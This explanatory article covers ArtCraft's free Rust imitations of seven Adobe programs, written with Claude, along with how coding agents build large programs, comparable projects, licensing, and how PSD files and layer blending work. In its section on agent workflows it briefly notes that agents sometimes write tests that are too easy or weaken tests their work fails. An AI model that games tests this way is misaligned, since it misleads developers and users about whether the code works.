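# ArtCraft's free, AI-written imitation of Adobe's creative software

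## What was released, and by whom

At the start of October 2026, Brandon Thomas, a software engineer in Atlanta, released free imitations of seven Adobe programs. Adobe is an American company that sells subscriptions to the image editor Photoshop and to other programs that many professionals use to draw, edit film and lay out magazines. Anyone may read and change the code of Thomas's versions. He made them in the programming language Rust with Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic. He released them under the name ArtCraft, which until then had belonged to a tool for making images and video with AI.

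In *Someone Vibe Coded a Free Knockoff of Adobe Creative Suite*, published on the technology site Gizmodo on 7 October, Pearl (2026) reported that the Photoshop imitation had gone online the week before. Thomas announced the whole set on X on 3 October: "I've vibe coded replacements to 7 of Adobe's apps in Rust." The post had about 57,000 views by the time the newsletter Popular AI (2026) reproduced it in *ArtCraft review*.

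He also wrote on Reddit's r/SaaS, a forum for people who sell software by subscription, that AI had helped him recreate "7 of the top Adobe apps". On r/creativecloud, a forum about Adobe's subscription, a user called u/ai_art_is_art presented the suite as their own work, so this was presumably Thomas too. By 8 October that second post was gone, according to Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude*, though a comment with links to the code was still up. Other users had replied, warning about safety and doubting how well the programs worked.

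Thomas was more guarded on Hacker News, a forum read by programmers. Pearl quotes him there as calling the apps an early alpha and "not anywhere close to ready". He invited other developers to contribute and offered to pay for bug reports. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that this came after the Reddit campaign, in which he had forecast roughly full parity with Adobe within a month.

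### The seven apps

Some headlines about the release use the name "Creative Suite", a software bundle Adobe no longer makes. Customers paid for it once and could keep using that version for as long as they had a computer that would run it. The last version, CS6, came out in 2012. A year later, Adobe announced that new versions of its programs would come only through Creative Cloud, its current subscription bundle. Customers who stop paying for Creative Cloud lose the use of the programs.

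Many users never forgave Adobe for moving to subscriptions. Hackaday's *the other way to fight software rental* (2023) described art and design as a field hurt by software rental, and reported that the artist Stuart Semple was launching a rival suite, named Abode, for a one-off price. In Tedium's *What ArtCraft's Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026), Ernie Smith listed the move among the things that drove him away from Adobe. He thought one use for Thomas's apps might be opening old files that otherwise require a paid Creative Cloud account.

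The table lists the seven apps as of 5 October, with the purpose and condition ArtCraft gave for each on its *Crafting Apps* list.

| App | Adobe program it imitates | Purpose | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoCraft | Photoshop | Editing images | Early alpha |
| VectorCraft | Illustrator | Drawing with scalable lines and shapes | In development |
| FilmCraft | Premiere | Editing video | In development |
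| LightCraft | Lightroom | Sorting photographs and developing raw camera files | In development |
| PrintCraft | Acrobat Pro | Reading, combining, splitting and securing PDFs | Early alpha |
| EffectCraft | After Effects | Motion graphics and visual effects | In development |
| DesignCraft | InDesign | Page layout and publishing | In development |

An alpha is an early test version of software that its makers know to be incomplete and faulty. A beta normally follows, with most of the features in place and a wider public looking for bugs. ArtCraft's list doesn't define "in development", but it presumably meant something less finished than alpha, since PhotoCraft was the only one of the seven marked as having installers ready. The labels are imprecise, though. On Hacker News, Thomas called all of the apps early alpha, and by 8 October Smith was already running a downloaded copy of DesignCraft,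 with an update released minutes earlier.

ArtCraft planned versions of all seven apps for macOS, Windows and Linux, and of all but FilmCraft for the web browser. Adobe does not offer Creative Cloud for Linux. ArtCraft also promised layouts and keyboard shortcuts that Adobe's customers already know, and said that the apps work on files on the user's own machine rather than through a cloud service. AI agents can also operate the apps, through typed commands or the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

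Thomas picked seven of the best-known apps in Creative Cloud, a bundle that Adobe advertises as having more than twenty. Some coverage made the set sound more complete. Leong (2026), in *Dev Uses AI To Build Clones Of Photoshop And Entire Adobe Suite*, described an alternative to all of Creative Cloud. Tom's Hardware mentioned an "ImageCraft" that is not on ArtCraft's list and appears to be a mistake.

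ArtCraft's *Press Kit* still had an icon for PrintCraft on 7 October, but the next day the company's home page called the program PdfCraft. The list soon grew beyond seven programs. Harper (2026), in *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office*, reported on 13 October that the project had added apps of the kind found in Microsoft Office. The same day, Popular AI named WordCraft for documents, GridCraft for spreadsheets and DeckCraft for presentations, as well as SoundCraft for audio and CADCraft for technical drawing.

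That makes twelve apps, but Digital Camera World describes the picture it ran with Harris's *AI just built fully working clones of Photoshop* (2026) on 13 October as having thirteen icons. The extra icon could be ArtCraft's older AI tool or the launcher through which the company had begun to distribute the apps, but that is a guess. By 14 October, the button on ArtCraft's *VectorCraft* page offered the launcher instead of the app by itself.

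A month later, Thomas was describing plans that went well beyond office software. *AI Ambition* (Gen-ai.news, 2026), a digest of an interview piece from the newsletter Latent Space, reports that he described the Photoshop imitation as a proof of concept and that his larger aim is to use AI to rebuild basic software and internet infrastructure on more open terms. In *How I cloned Adobe with AI*, posted on 19 November, the blogger Else (2026) linked to a recording of a talk by Thomas and summed up his mission as open-sourcing everything.

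### Thomas and ArtCraft

Most of what the coverage reports about Thomas's career comes from Thomas himself. In the r/SaaS post he called himself a "15-year industry veteran" whose work ranged from payment systems to "advanced robotics and optics automation". He wrote that the payment systems moved billions of dollars a day and were "six-nines" systems, meaning that they worked 99.9999 percent of the time, or failed for about half a minute a year. He also claimed roughly a decade of experience with Rust, according to TechSpot's *Software is over*. The Rust claim is more relevant to the apps than the robotics work, because someone who knows the language can check what the AI has written in it.

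His stated motive was irritation at Adobe's cancellation fees. Leong quotes him as having met "the dark pattern ‘cancellation fee’ one too many times". A dark pattern is a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Adobe had by then faced a government lawsuit over its fees for leaving an annual plan early, and had settled it.

Harper's description of Thomas as the "primary developer" is probably the most accurate. ArtCraft credits the apps to "the ArtCraft team", Thomas said on Reddit that the project has a team behind it, and gen-ai.news gives his title as CEO. Leong and Tom's Hardware both wrote of a lone or solo developer. The size of the team is unclear.

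ArtCraft is much older than the Adobe imitations. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates its repository, the online folder that holds the project's code and history, to 31 March 2022. By April 2026, about 1,500 users of GitHub, which hosts the repository, had bookmarked it with a star, a respectable number for a specialist tool but far from widespread popularity.

The older product is a desktop program for people who find that typing a description into an AI image generator gives them too little control. ArtCraft's *Controllable AI for Artists* page shows users placing and posing characters in a three-dimensional scene, cutting out backgrounds and arranging layers, after which an AI model renders the shot. Available models include ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 and Google's Nano Banana 2. Thomas's company was therefore already writing creative software for artists in Rust before Claude Opus 5.5 began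 writing PhotoCraft.

ArtCraft also sells tokens, a kind of prepaid credit for the models, since generating each image or video costs money. Harper describes optional paid subscriptions that include tokens. This is a little at odds with the home page, where the company urges artists to "Stop renting from websites" and promises "No aggregator between you and the models", though the program itself is free to use.

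Thomas has said that the token business will help pay for the seven free apps, TechSpot reported. He presumably also hopes that the apps will bring customers to the token business. A designer looking for a free Photoshop arrives on a site whose menu links to an image generator, a video generator and a price list, and people who edit pictures for a living are the kind of customers such a business wants. The apps have also brought ArtCraft more press in a week than a specialist AI tool could normally expect. These commercial benefits are compatible with his stated motive, a dislike of cancellation fees.

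### Open source and permissive licences

A program can be called "free" simply because it has no price. For it to be open source, as defined by the Open Source Initiative, a non-profit, its maker must publish the source code under a licence that lets anyone run the program for any purpose, change it, and share or sell it with or without the changes.

ArtCraft describes its licences as permissive, meaning that people can distribute modified versions without publishing the source code. Wedelek (2026) names the licences as MIT or Apache 2.0 in *Powstaje otwartoźródłowa alternatywa dla aplikacji Adobe*, a report for the Polish site TwojePC. Both require little beyond keeping the copyright and licence notices, and Apache 2.0 also expressly permits the use of any patents that the contributors hold on the code. GIMP, the best-known open-source image editor, instead uses the GNU General Public License,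 which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish its source code on the same terms.

The licence of the older ArtCraft program is less clear. SourceForge (2026), a software directory, lists it as MIT, but Ecosyste.ms records it as "other", which usually means that the text does not match any standard licence.

PhotoCraft's permissive licence lets any company, including Adobe, use the code in a product whose own source stays secret. Other volunteers can borrow the code just as freely. Smith thinks this may turn out to be the apps' main value, because their techniques could turn up in other open-source design programs made with more care, and so reach people who never use the apps. If ArtCraft stopped developing the apps, anyone could continue from the last published version.

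### How far "vibe coded" fits

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. As he described it, the programmer tells an AI in ordinary language what to build, accepts its changes without reading them, pastes any error message back in, and repeats until the program more or less works. Karpathy recommended it for throwaway weekend projects.

People soon began using "vibe coding" more broadly than he had meant it. Within weeks, the programmer Simon Willison objected that they were applying it to all programming with AI, including work in which a person reviews, tests and understands the code. Collins, the dictionary publisher, still made it the word of the year for 2025, with a definition broad enough to cover almost any code written with the help of an AI that understands plain English.

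The Crafting Apps, as ArtCraft calls them, are plainly vibe coded in the broad sense, and Thomas said so on X. The press has kept using the phrase. On 1 November Engadget summed up Dent's *AI software clones are coming for big-name companies like Adobe* (2026) with the words "Vibe-coded clones", and on 12 November The Week used the verb in the page title of Rao's *AI is fomenting an open-source retaliation* (2026).

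Karpathy's sense fits less well. Thomas told Reddit that he was "not just some casual vibe coder", and he does have the training to judge Rust code. He also means the apps to last, with numbered releases and money for people who find bugs. Smith described the method as "clean-room techniques in a vibe-coded environment". Clean-room work is a slow, legally cautious method in which programmers rebuild a product from a description of what it does, without seeing the original's code, and it is very different from vibe coding in Karpathy's sense. But Thomas's experience shows only that he could read what Claude wrote. Whether Karpathy's sense applies depends on how much of it he did read, and on what he relied on to catch mistakes in the rest.

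## How the apps were written with Claude

Programmers who let an AI write a large program rarely read all of it. They focus on describing what the program should do and on automatic checks that catch the AI's mistakes. Thomas used Claude Opus 5.5, a model that can only produce text by itself. A tool such as Anthropic's Claude Code turns it into a coding agent by letting it open and change files, run commands and read their output. It can then write, test and correct code over many steps without waiting for a person.

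### How a coding agent builds a large program

The work usually starts with a written specification. For an image editor, this might list every tool and menu command, describe how each should behave, and set some rules for the code. The specification is in a file next to the code because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time and doesn't remember earlier sessions. The agent reads this file before doing anything else.

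Next, the programmer or another agent divides the specification into tasks small enough for one session, such as adding a command that rotates the picture by 90 degrees. The code that holds the picture in memory and draws it on the screen has to come first, because no tool can work without it. Mistakes in that code are hard to fix later, since the rest of the program depends on it.

The agent takes a task, reads the code the task affects and writes the new code. Then it runs the compiler, which translates the code into instructions a processor can carry out. If the compiler finds an error, it prints a message that points to the line. The agent changes the line and compiles again, often many times in a few minutes.

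Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing, so the agent also writes and runs tests, which are short programs that call the new command and check the result. For example, rotating a picture by 90 degrees four times must give back the original, pixel for pixel. The tests stay in the project, and the agent reruns all of them after each change to catch new features that break old ones.

This works only as well as the tests do. Agents sometimes write tests that are too easy, or weaken tests that their work fails. One remedy is to have the result judged by other agents that haven't seen how it was produced. Anthropic's *Meet the winners of our Claude Opus 4.8 Build Day hackathon* describes a team whose software used Claude to reconstruct historical buildings in 3D. Separate agents graded each reconstruction, and the software kept correcting the placement of the parts until all 20 tests passed.

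Several agents can also write code at once, each on its own copy, and merge their changes into a shared version. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a large trial of this in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. Each agent claimed a task by putting a small file in a shared folder, so that the others would pick something else. This worked well while there were many unrelated tests to fix. But when the agents tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. An image editor should be easier to divide among agents, at least once its foundations are in place, because features such as a blur filter and a text tool share little code.

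### What Thomas has disclosed

Thomas has named the model and the programming language and described his own experience as an engineer, but he has said much less about how he used the model. Gen-ai.news reports that the team relied on AI for features such as layers and masks, and that the engineers' work shifted towards directing and refining what the AI produced. Most people work with coding agents this way, so this account gives little detail specific to the project.

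PhotoCraft is said to have been built in two weeks, but this is unconfirmed. The figure comes from the headline "Photoshop Cloned by AI in Two Weeks" on PHLEARN's *ArtCraft* (2026), an article that the photography teacher Aaron Nace published on 15 October. Pearl, who drew on Thomas's own posts, gave no build time. Two weeks is plausible, since Carlini's agents took about as long to write their compiler. But PhotoCraft had been online for about two weeks when Nace's article appeared, so the headline might refer to the time since its release.

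**Cost.** Thomas does not seem to have published what the apps cost to write. The closest figure is an estimate by a developer who writes as Shokunin Studio and spent months following imitations of Adobe's programs. *A Dozen Vibe-Coded Photoshops, and Zero Decent Brushstrokes* (Hermes, 2026), a blog post by an AI model, summarised the developer's report of 9 October, which estimated that the largest project spent more than $50,000 in two weeks and that every project spent at least about $2,000. The money went on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies count when charging for a model's input and output, and not on ArtCraft's prepaid credits.

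Shokunin Studio deliberately left the largest project unnamed. ArtCraft is the obvious candidate, given the attention it was getting, but that is a guess. According to the report, the project had 165 developers, up from 70 at an earlier count, and they were using Claude to submit hundreds of proposed changes a day. If this was ArtCraft, the $50,000 may be mostly what volunteers spent after the release, and would then be a poor guide to what the first versions cost Thomas.

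Thomas's announcements, as the press quoted them, did not give the size or number of agents. According to InfoQ, the project's roadmap put the remaining work at 2,300 to 4,100 agent-hours, where an agent-hour is one hour of work by one coding agent. Thomas forecast full parity within a month, or about 720 hours, which would require roughly three to six agents working day and night. This estimate covers only the work of finishing the apps, and he may have used more or fewer agents to start them.

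It is unclear how much of the code Thomas read. Carlini's compiler came to about 100,000 lines. Reviewing that much at 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful work, would take 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time reading. If the seven apps together are at least that long and the two-week figure is right, Thomas cannot have read most of the code carefully before he released it. He would have had to rely on compiler checks, tests and trying the programs out.

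He may have explained more of this in the talk to which Else linked in November.

### Why Rust suits an agent

Thomas may have picked Rust partly out of habit. He says he has used it for about a decade, and ArtCraft's older program was already about 75 percent Rust. But the language also suits this way of working, because its compiler catches many mistakes that in other languages appear only when the program runs.

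If an agent adds a new kind of layer to an image editor written in the usual Rust style, the compiler will list each place in the code that does not yet handle it, and the agent can work through the list. In Python, which is more permissive, the same gaps might appear only when a user opens the wrong menu. Rust's compiler also rejects code in which two parts of a program could change the same memory at the same time. Such bugs are hard to find by testing because they may appear only once in a thousand runs. The compiler's strictness also has security benefits. The main drawback is that large Rust programs compile slowly, so an agent spends a good deal of its time waiting.

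Asleson (2026), in *RasterLab*, described building a photo editor in Rust with Claude Code. Two of the bugs were in code that was valid Rust, so the compiler could not catch them. The first was in the histogram, a chart of how many pixels have each brightness. Claude's code copied a whole table of numbers once for every pixel, so a job that should have taken 5 milliseconds took 400. The second was in the noise reduction, which is supposed to smooth out grain but keep real detail. Claude's code looked for detail in the grainy picture instead of the smoothed one, so it treated the grain as detail and put it back, and the tool did almost nothing at normal settings. Asleson had to work out the cause of the noise problem, which took some time.

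### Graphics and the browser

ArtCraft says the apps are native programs and use neither Electron nor web views. Electron is a popular tool that lets developers write an app as a web page and ship it with a browser to run it. This saves work, but such apps tend to use a lot of memory and can perform poorly at heavy image editing.

A native program has to reach the computer's graphics chip through the system's own interface, which is Metal on Apple devices, DirectX 12 on Windows and normally Vulkan on Linux. Newer web browsers offer a fourth, WebGPU. Writing the drawing code separately for each would mean more work and more bugs. Rust programmers usually avoid this with a library called wgpu, which takes one set of drawing commands and passes them on to any of the four. An agent can then write and test a feature once, but it still has to check the result on each system, because graphics drivers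 differ and a fault may appear on only one of them.

The agent builds the browser versions by compiling the same Rust code to WebAssembly, a format that browsers can run at close to the speed of a native program. FilmCraft has no browser version, perhaps because video editors rely heavily on hardware and system software to decode video, and browsers have only limited access to both.

Speed is a convenient target for an agent because the agent can measure the result itself. According to the VectorCraft page, the app draws 20,000 shapes in about 27 milliseconds on a high-resolution screen, and its interface runs at 120 frames a second. At 27 milliseconds per frame, the app would draw only about 37 frames a second, so the 120 figure must apply to menus and panels, or to simpler drawings.

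### Letting an agent operate the apps

An agent works through text, even when the program it is writing has windows and buttons made for someone with a screen and a mouse. It can take screenshots and simulate clicks, but this is slow, and small errors in the picture are easy to miss.

The Crafting Apps offer three other ways for an agent to control them. It can type commands, send messages to a running app in JSON (a text format for structured data), or connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An app that uses MCP gives the agent a list of actions to choose from, with a description of each. VectorCraft also comes with a separate command-line tool that opens no window, which ArtCraft describes as "for scripts and agents". The app saves its drawings in JSON too, so an agent can read a saved file to check whether a circle is where it should be.

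With controls like these, an agent that has just written the rotate command can open a test picture, rotate it, save it and compare the file with the correct result. If the two differ, the agent can revise the code and try again, hundreds of times overnight. ArtCraft advertises the controls for automation. Thomas may not have used them to test the apps during development, but it would be odd to build them and not do so.

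Adobe also lets AI models operate its programs. In April 2026, it launched a connector that lets Claude carry out multi-step jobs using Photoshop, Illustrator and other Creative Cloud apps (Adobe, 2026). It was one of nine connectors that Anthropic released for creative software that day, according to *Making Creative Tools Agent-Native* (2026). The connector for Blender, a free 3D program, relies on Blender's existing scripting commands. Agent control therefore does not distinguish ArtCraft's products from Adobe's, but ArtCraft has an advantage in development because Claude can both operate PhotoCraft and change its code.

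### Photoshop as a specification

Writing the specification is often the hardest part of a software project, because people disagree about what they want or find out only after seeing a first version. Someone imitating Photoshop can skip nearly all of this. Adobe has sold the program since 1990 and publishes a manual for it, and many books and tutorials explain what each slider does. Claude was probably trained on a lot of them. The menu names, keyboard shortcuts and panel order are already settled, and the agents can use the list of features to decide what to do next.

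An existing program can also supply the right answers. Carlini used GCC, a long-established C compiler, to keep the sixteen agents from all working on the same bug. GCC compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest. If the result failed to run, the fault had to be in that smaller group of files, so each agent could work on a different bug. A developer could likewise apply the same filter in Photoshop and PhotoCraft and have an agent compare the pixels. It is unclear whether Thomas did this, but it would bear on his claim of clean-room work.

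An agent does best with a specification that comes with its own tests, because it can keep working until all of them pass. Photoshop has no public set of tests, and its manual describes only what a user sees. For example, the manual covers a brush's size and hardness settings but not how Adobe's engineers keep the brush smooth on an enormous picture, which depends on how the program divides the picture up and moves the pieces in and out of memory. Hermes makes this point about brushes in particular. An agent can copy the menu from the documentation, but it has to work out the engineering from scratch.

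### Other software built by agents

RasterLab is the closest comparison, as it is also an image editor that Claude wrote in Rust. Asleson wanted to find out how good an editor a $20 Claude subscription could produce in a month. By the end of the first week, it could crop, rotate and undo, and its edits left the original photograph intact. It gained spot healing, panorama stitching and many other features in the second and third weeks, and a searchable photo library in the fourth. The finished editor had 35 editing operations.

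Asleson set the direction and reviewed the output, and Claude wrote nearly all the code. The overall design was sound from the start, but Claude was repeatedly wrong about speed. It predicted that storing the results of earlier edits would make the sliders feel responsive, but each movement still took 800 milliseconds. The fix was to show a preview at a quarter of the width and height while the user drags a slider, which leaves a sixteenth of the pixels to compute. Asleson considers the result usable and more than a toy, but still calls it an alpha.

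A subscription costs the same however much the customer uses it, up to a limit, so heavy users often get far more for their money than they would if they paid by the token. *Building low-level software with only coding agents* describes how Lee Robinson built an image compressor called pixo in five days without writing any code by hand. The work took 520 agent sessions and 350 million tokens, which came to $287 when priced by the token. Pixo is a much smaller program than RasterLab.

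| Project | What the agents made | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RasterLab | Raw photo editor in Rust | One month | About $20 | Usable alpha |
| pixo | Image compressor in Rust | Five days | $287 | Nearly as fast as a heavily optimised older library |
| Anthropic's C compiler | About 100,000 lines of Rust | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Compiles Linux, but the programs it produces run slowly |
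| Bun | Rewrite of an existing program in Rust | Unknown | Unknown | Whole codebase rewritten |
| Crafting Apps | Imitations of seven Adobe programs in Rust | Perhaps two weeks | Unknown | Early versions, some marked alpha |

Other people had used agents to write a lot of graphics code before ArtCraft. onusoz (2026) reported using OpenAI's Codex over one Christmas holiday to write 75,000 lines of Rust, including an animation engine and a library for drawing user interfaces, but did not give the cost.

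Claude Code rewrote Bun in Rust in spring 2026. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser, and Anthropic had bought the company behind it in December 2025. In *AI agent successfully moves Adobe Lightroom to Linux*, Masiero mentions the rewrite as an example of more complex work but doesn't say how long it took or what it cost. The job differed from ArtCraft's because an agent that translates a program from one language to another can read the original code line by line. Thomas couldn't read Photoshop's code, which is secret, so ArtCraft's task was harder in that respect.

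Masiero writes mainly about a user who took a shortcut by asking Claude Opus 4.7 to get Adobe's own Lightroom running on Linux and publish the instructions. The work took 55 million tokens and a few follow-up questions. Claude wrote replacements for the parts of Windows that Lightroom needs, and the program then ran almost without faults. For a photographer who wants Lightroom on Linux, this is probably a better option than LightCraft for now, but it still requires an Adobe subscription.

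### "Where are the vibecoded Photoshops?"

In May 2026 a programmer known as gizmo64k published an essay under that title. gizmo64k argued that if AI now did the hard part of programming, the world should be full of serious new software, but "the category is empty." According to Hermes, the essay drew 372 comments on Hacker News and nobody offered a counterexample.

In the essay, gizmo64k explained this by dividing programming skill into three levels. The lowest is writing the code. Above it is judgment, such as knowing which ugly solution is good enough to ship, and above that is architecture, the large decisions about how a program fits together. gizmo64k thought AI had made the lowest level almost effortless, but that the other two had always been what held people back.

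The category was not quite empty even then. Asleson had published RasterLab in April, but few people had heard of it, and a raw photo editor is closer to Lightroom than to Photoshop. By October, Shokunin Studio counted about a dozen imitations of Photoshop and other Adobe apps. *When rebuilding software gets cheap* (Neely, 2026) reported that ArtCraft alone had 17 open-source apps by late November. If the essay's claim was that nobody could produce such an app, ArtCraft has disproved it. Pearl put a new head on the Mona Lisa in about a minute, using commands located where a Photoshop user would look for them.

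The apps are a weaker answer to the argument about skill, because Thomas is an experienced engineer whose company already made graphics software in Rust. He could supply the judgment and architecture himself, so his apps cannot show that AI has made those skills unnecessary. Hermes goes further, arguing that a model cannot produce a good brush engine at all because good ones come from years of complaints by professionals. That seems too strong. Claude's first attempts at fast sliders in RasterLab also failed, but a month later the program was fast enough that Asleson had stopped complaining.

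In November Thomas told a conference that the Photoshop imitation had passed 60 percent feature parity. According to Neely, the project claimed on its GitHub page about 76 percent for breadth of features but only 46 percent for readiness for professional use. One would expect this gap from agents working through a list of Photoshop's features, since adding a tool is quicker than making it dependable. InfoQ had reported readiness of 45 percent in October. If the two readiness figures measure the same thing, the apps had gained one point in about a month, which is how long Thomas had expected it would take to catch up with Adobe.

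## How PhotoCraft opens Adobe files and combines layers

Whether a professional can switch to PhotoCraft depends partly on how well it handles PSD, Photoshop's own file format. A designer may have ten years of work in PSD files and clients who keep sending more. If an old poster opens with its headline in the wrong place, someone has to fix it by hand. The files also have to go back to clients and printers, who will open them in Photoshop and expect every layer to be where it was. Popular AI advised readers to try the apps on copies of their real projects before cancelling their Adobe subscriptions.

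A JPEG holds one finished picture, so it is much easier to open than a PSD, which keeps the picture in pieces that a person can still edit. The program that opens a PSD has to put those pieces together.

### What a PSD contains

Adobe (2019) publishes a specification of the PSD format so that other companies' programs can read and write it. A PSD file starts with a 26-byte header that gives the image's width and height, the number of bits per colour value and the colour mode, such as RGB for screens or CMYK for print. Each side can be up to 30,000 pixels long. PSB, the variant for very large images, allows 300,000 and is otherwise nearly the same.

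A short section, empty in most pictures, follows the header. Next is a list of settings such as guides, print resolution and the colour profile. The layers come next and cause most of the difficulty. For each one, Photoshop writes a record with the rectangle the layer occupies, a four-character code for its blend mode and one byte for its opacity. The opacity value runs from 0 for transparent to 255 for opaque, so 60 percent is stored as 153. A layer can also have a mask, a greyscale picture that hides the layer wherever it is black.

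An adjustment layer, such as Levels or Curves, has no picture of its own. It changes the colours of the layers beneath it, and the file stores only its settings. Adobe's list has codes for 16 kinds of adjustment, not counting plain fills and an outdated version of Hue/Saturation. ArtCraft also claims 16 adjustment layers on its *PhotoCraft* page, presumably the same ones. A text layer stores both a picture of the words and the words themselves, with their font and size, so that someone can edit them.

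The last section of a PSD file is a flattened picture, with all the layers already combined. Programs that can't combine layers rely on this picture, but Photoshop leaves it out if the user turns off "maximize compatibility". PhotoshopAPI's developers warn that files written with this programming library misbehave in programs such as Lightroom because they lack a valid flattened picture. A PSD that looks right in a new program is therefore only weak evidence that the program can combine layers, since it may be showing Photoshop's flattened picture.

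### What Adobe's specification leaves out

Adobe warns at the start that the specification "does not explain how to interpret the data." For example, it gives "sLit" as the code for the blend mode Soft Light, but no formula for calculating the colours. It also omits the settings for duotones, pictures printed in a few chosen inks, and describes some text data only as raw bytes for Photoshop's text engine. The format of Photoshop's cloud documents is private. The Library of Congress' *Adobe Photoshop Family*, a guide for archivists, therefore classes PSD as partly documented.

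Programmers who have worked from the specification tend to complain about it. The developers of psd-tools, a Python library, call the specification "far from complete" and inaccurate in places. The documentation of *rawpsd 0.2.2*, a smaller Rust library, says users will sometimes have to inspect files in a hex editor, which displays their raw bytes. The post *psd support now available* (2019), from the free image editor PhotoDemon, retells a famous rant complaining that wherever there are two ways to do something, PSD uses both.

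Under the specification, a layer's name can appear twice, once in an old text format and once in Unicode, the modern standard that covers most of the world's scripts. Opacity runs from 0 to 255 in a layer record but from 0 to 100 in the settings for the global mask. A program that confuses the two scales will still open the file but draw something too faint or too solid.

Under a clean-room rule, ArtCraft's developers work from public specifications and from watching Adobe's programs run. A developer who needs a formula that the specifications omit can layer one known colour over another in Photoshop, record the result, and repeat with other colours until the pattern is clear. This works well for blend modes, which have few inputs, but much less well for text.

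### How layers combine

An image editor combines layers from the bottom up. It works out what the second layer does to the first, then treats the result as the backdrop for the third, and so on. If the backdrop is opaque, the usual formula is:

result = (1 − a) × backdrop + a × blend(backdrop, source)

The backdrop is the value of one pixel in the picture so far, and the source is the value of the same pixel in the new layer. Both range from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), and in an RGB picture the program normally does the calculation separately for red, green and blue. The number a is how strongly the new layer covers the backdrop at that pixel. It is the layer's opacity multiplied by the mask's value and the pixel's own opacity.

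The "blend" part depends on the blend mode. In Normal mode, it is the source, and in Multiply mode, which people often use for shadows, it is the backdrop times the source.

Suppose the backdrop is 0.8, the source is 0.5 and a is 0.6. In Normal mode, the result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.62. In Multiply mode, the blend is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the result is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.56. On the 0 to 255 scale of an ordinary picture, these come to 158 and 143.

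Adobe lists 28 codes for blend modes, and some of the modes are more complicated. For Soft Light, programmers commonly use two formulas that differ only where a light layer covers a very dark backdrop. For a white layer over a backdrop of 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, one formula gives about 75 out of 255 and the other about 81. That difference would show up in a pixel-by-pixel comparison, though few people would notice it in a shadow.

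Mistakes with layer folders can be more visible. When a folder is in Pass Through mode, its layers blend with everything below the folder. In Normal mode, the program first combines the folder's layers, then places the result over the rest of the picture. If a folder contains a single Multiply layer, that layer darkens the picture in Pass Through mode but covers it in Normal mode.

### A sensible choice that gives the wrong picture

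An ordinary 8-bit picture records light on a curve that reserves more of the 256 levels for dark tones, where the eye is better at telling shades apart. So a value of 128, about half the maximum, stands for only about 22 percent of full light.

A program can therefore combine layers in two ways. It can mix the stored values directly, or it can convert them to light intensities, mix those and convert the result back. For a white layer at half opacity over black, the first method gives 128, the rounded midpoint between 0 and 255. The second gives about 188, the stored value for half of full light.

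Photoshop normally mixes the stored pixel values in 8-bit documents, so an imitation has to do the same. A programmer who has worked on 3D graphics might prefer to mix light intensities, which is closer to what happens when real lights overlap. But then a black shadow at half opacity over white comes out at 188 instead of 128. All the soft shadows in the document look too faint, and the edges of cut-out figures also change.

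The right choice also depends on the file. *PSD document format*, a guide for programmers, explains that 32-bit documents store light intensities directly, so a program has to treat them differently from other documents. The conversion can also vary slightly. The guide's sample code uses a simplified curve that turns half of full light into 186, while the exact curve of sRGB, the usual standard for screens, gives 188.

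An agent's own tests could easily miss a mistake like this. If Claude assumed that layers mix by intensity, it might write 188 into the test as the correct answer, and the program would pass. Comparing the program's output with Photoshop's would expose the error.

### The claim that 134 of 135 files survive

ArtCraft's main evidence for PhotoCraft's file support is one sentence on the app's page: "134 of 135 real-world test files round-trip byte for byte." In a round trip, a program opens a file and saves it again. If every byte of the new file matches the old one, the program has lost none of the file's data.

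This claim appeared on the page when PhotoCraft was at version 0.5.0. ArtCraft's public code history shows the first change to the app on 30 September or 1 October, and Popular AI found it at version 0.8.2 by 13 October. The program therefore reached this result within about two weeks of the first recorded change, although private work may have started earlier.

As a result, someone who opens a client's file to look at it and saves it out of habit does no damage. By contrast, *ag-psd 0.1.0*, another Rust library for PSD files, writes only 8-bit RGB, so a 16-bit photograph is saved with coarser colours, and it rejects CMYK files altogether.

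But a program that simply copied the file, without interpreting its contents, would score 135 out of 135 on the test. Real PSD software often copies the parts it can't interpret. For example, psd-tools keeps the bytes of unknown structures unchanged. It can read and write the low-level structure of a PSD, but it has only limited support for combining layers and cannot edit text layers or smart objects, which are files embedded in a picture as layers.

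PhotoCraft probably also keeps a file's original bytes until the user changes something, which is easier and safer than compressing everything again. The PSD format permits more than one way to compress the same row of pixels, so a program that recompressed everything would match the old file only if it made the same choices as Photoshop each time.

Duotones are an especially clear example of how a program can save a file correctly but display it incorrectly. Adobe does not document their ink settings, so it suggests that other programs show a duotone in grey and write the settings back unchanged. A program that did this would show a brown-tinted portrait in grey and still pass the round-trip test.

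Edits are harder because they may make stored data wrong. Photoshop stores the points of a path, an outline that can also serve as a mask, as fractions of the picture's width and height. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, a point at pixel 500 is stored as 0.5. If the user crops the picture to its leftmost 600 pixels, the point should stay at pixel 500, so its stored value must change to about 0.83. If the program left the value at 0.5, the point would move to pixel 300 and the outline would no longer fit.

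Other data has to change in more than one place. When someone corrects a spelling mistake in a headline, the program must update the words, the picture of the words and the flattened picture of the whole document. If it updates only the words, other programs may still show the mistake, and if it updates only the pictures, the old spelling may come back the next time someone edits the headline in Photoshop.

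Popular AI describes a different failure, in which a program displays a file but loses some of the information needed to edit it. Its reviewers called unreliable exchange of PSD files PhotoCraft's biggest weakness for professionals. The 134-of-135 figure doesn't rule out this problem.

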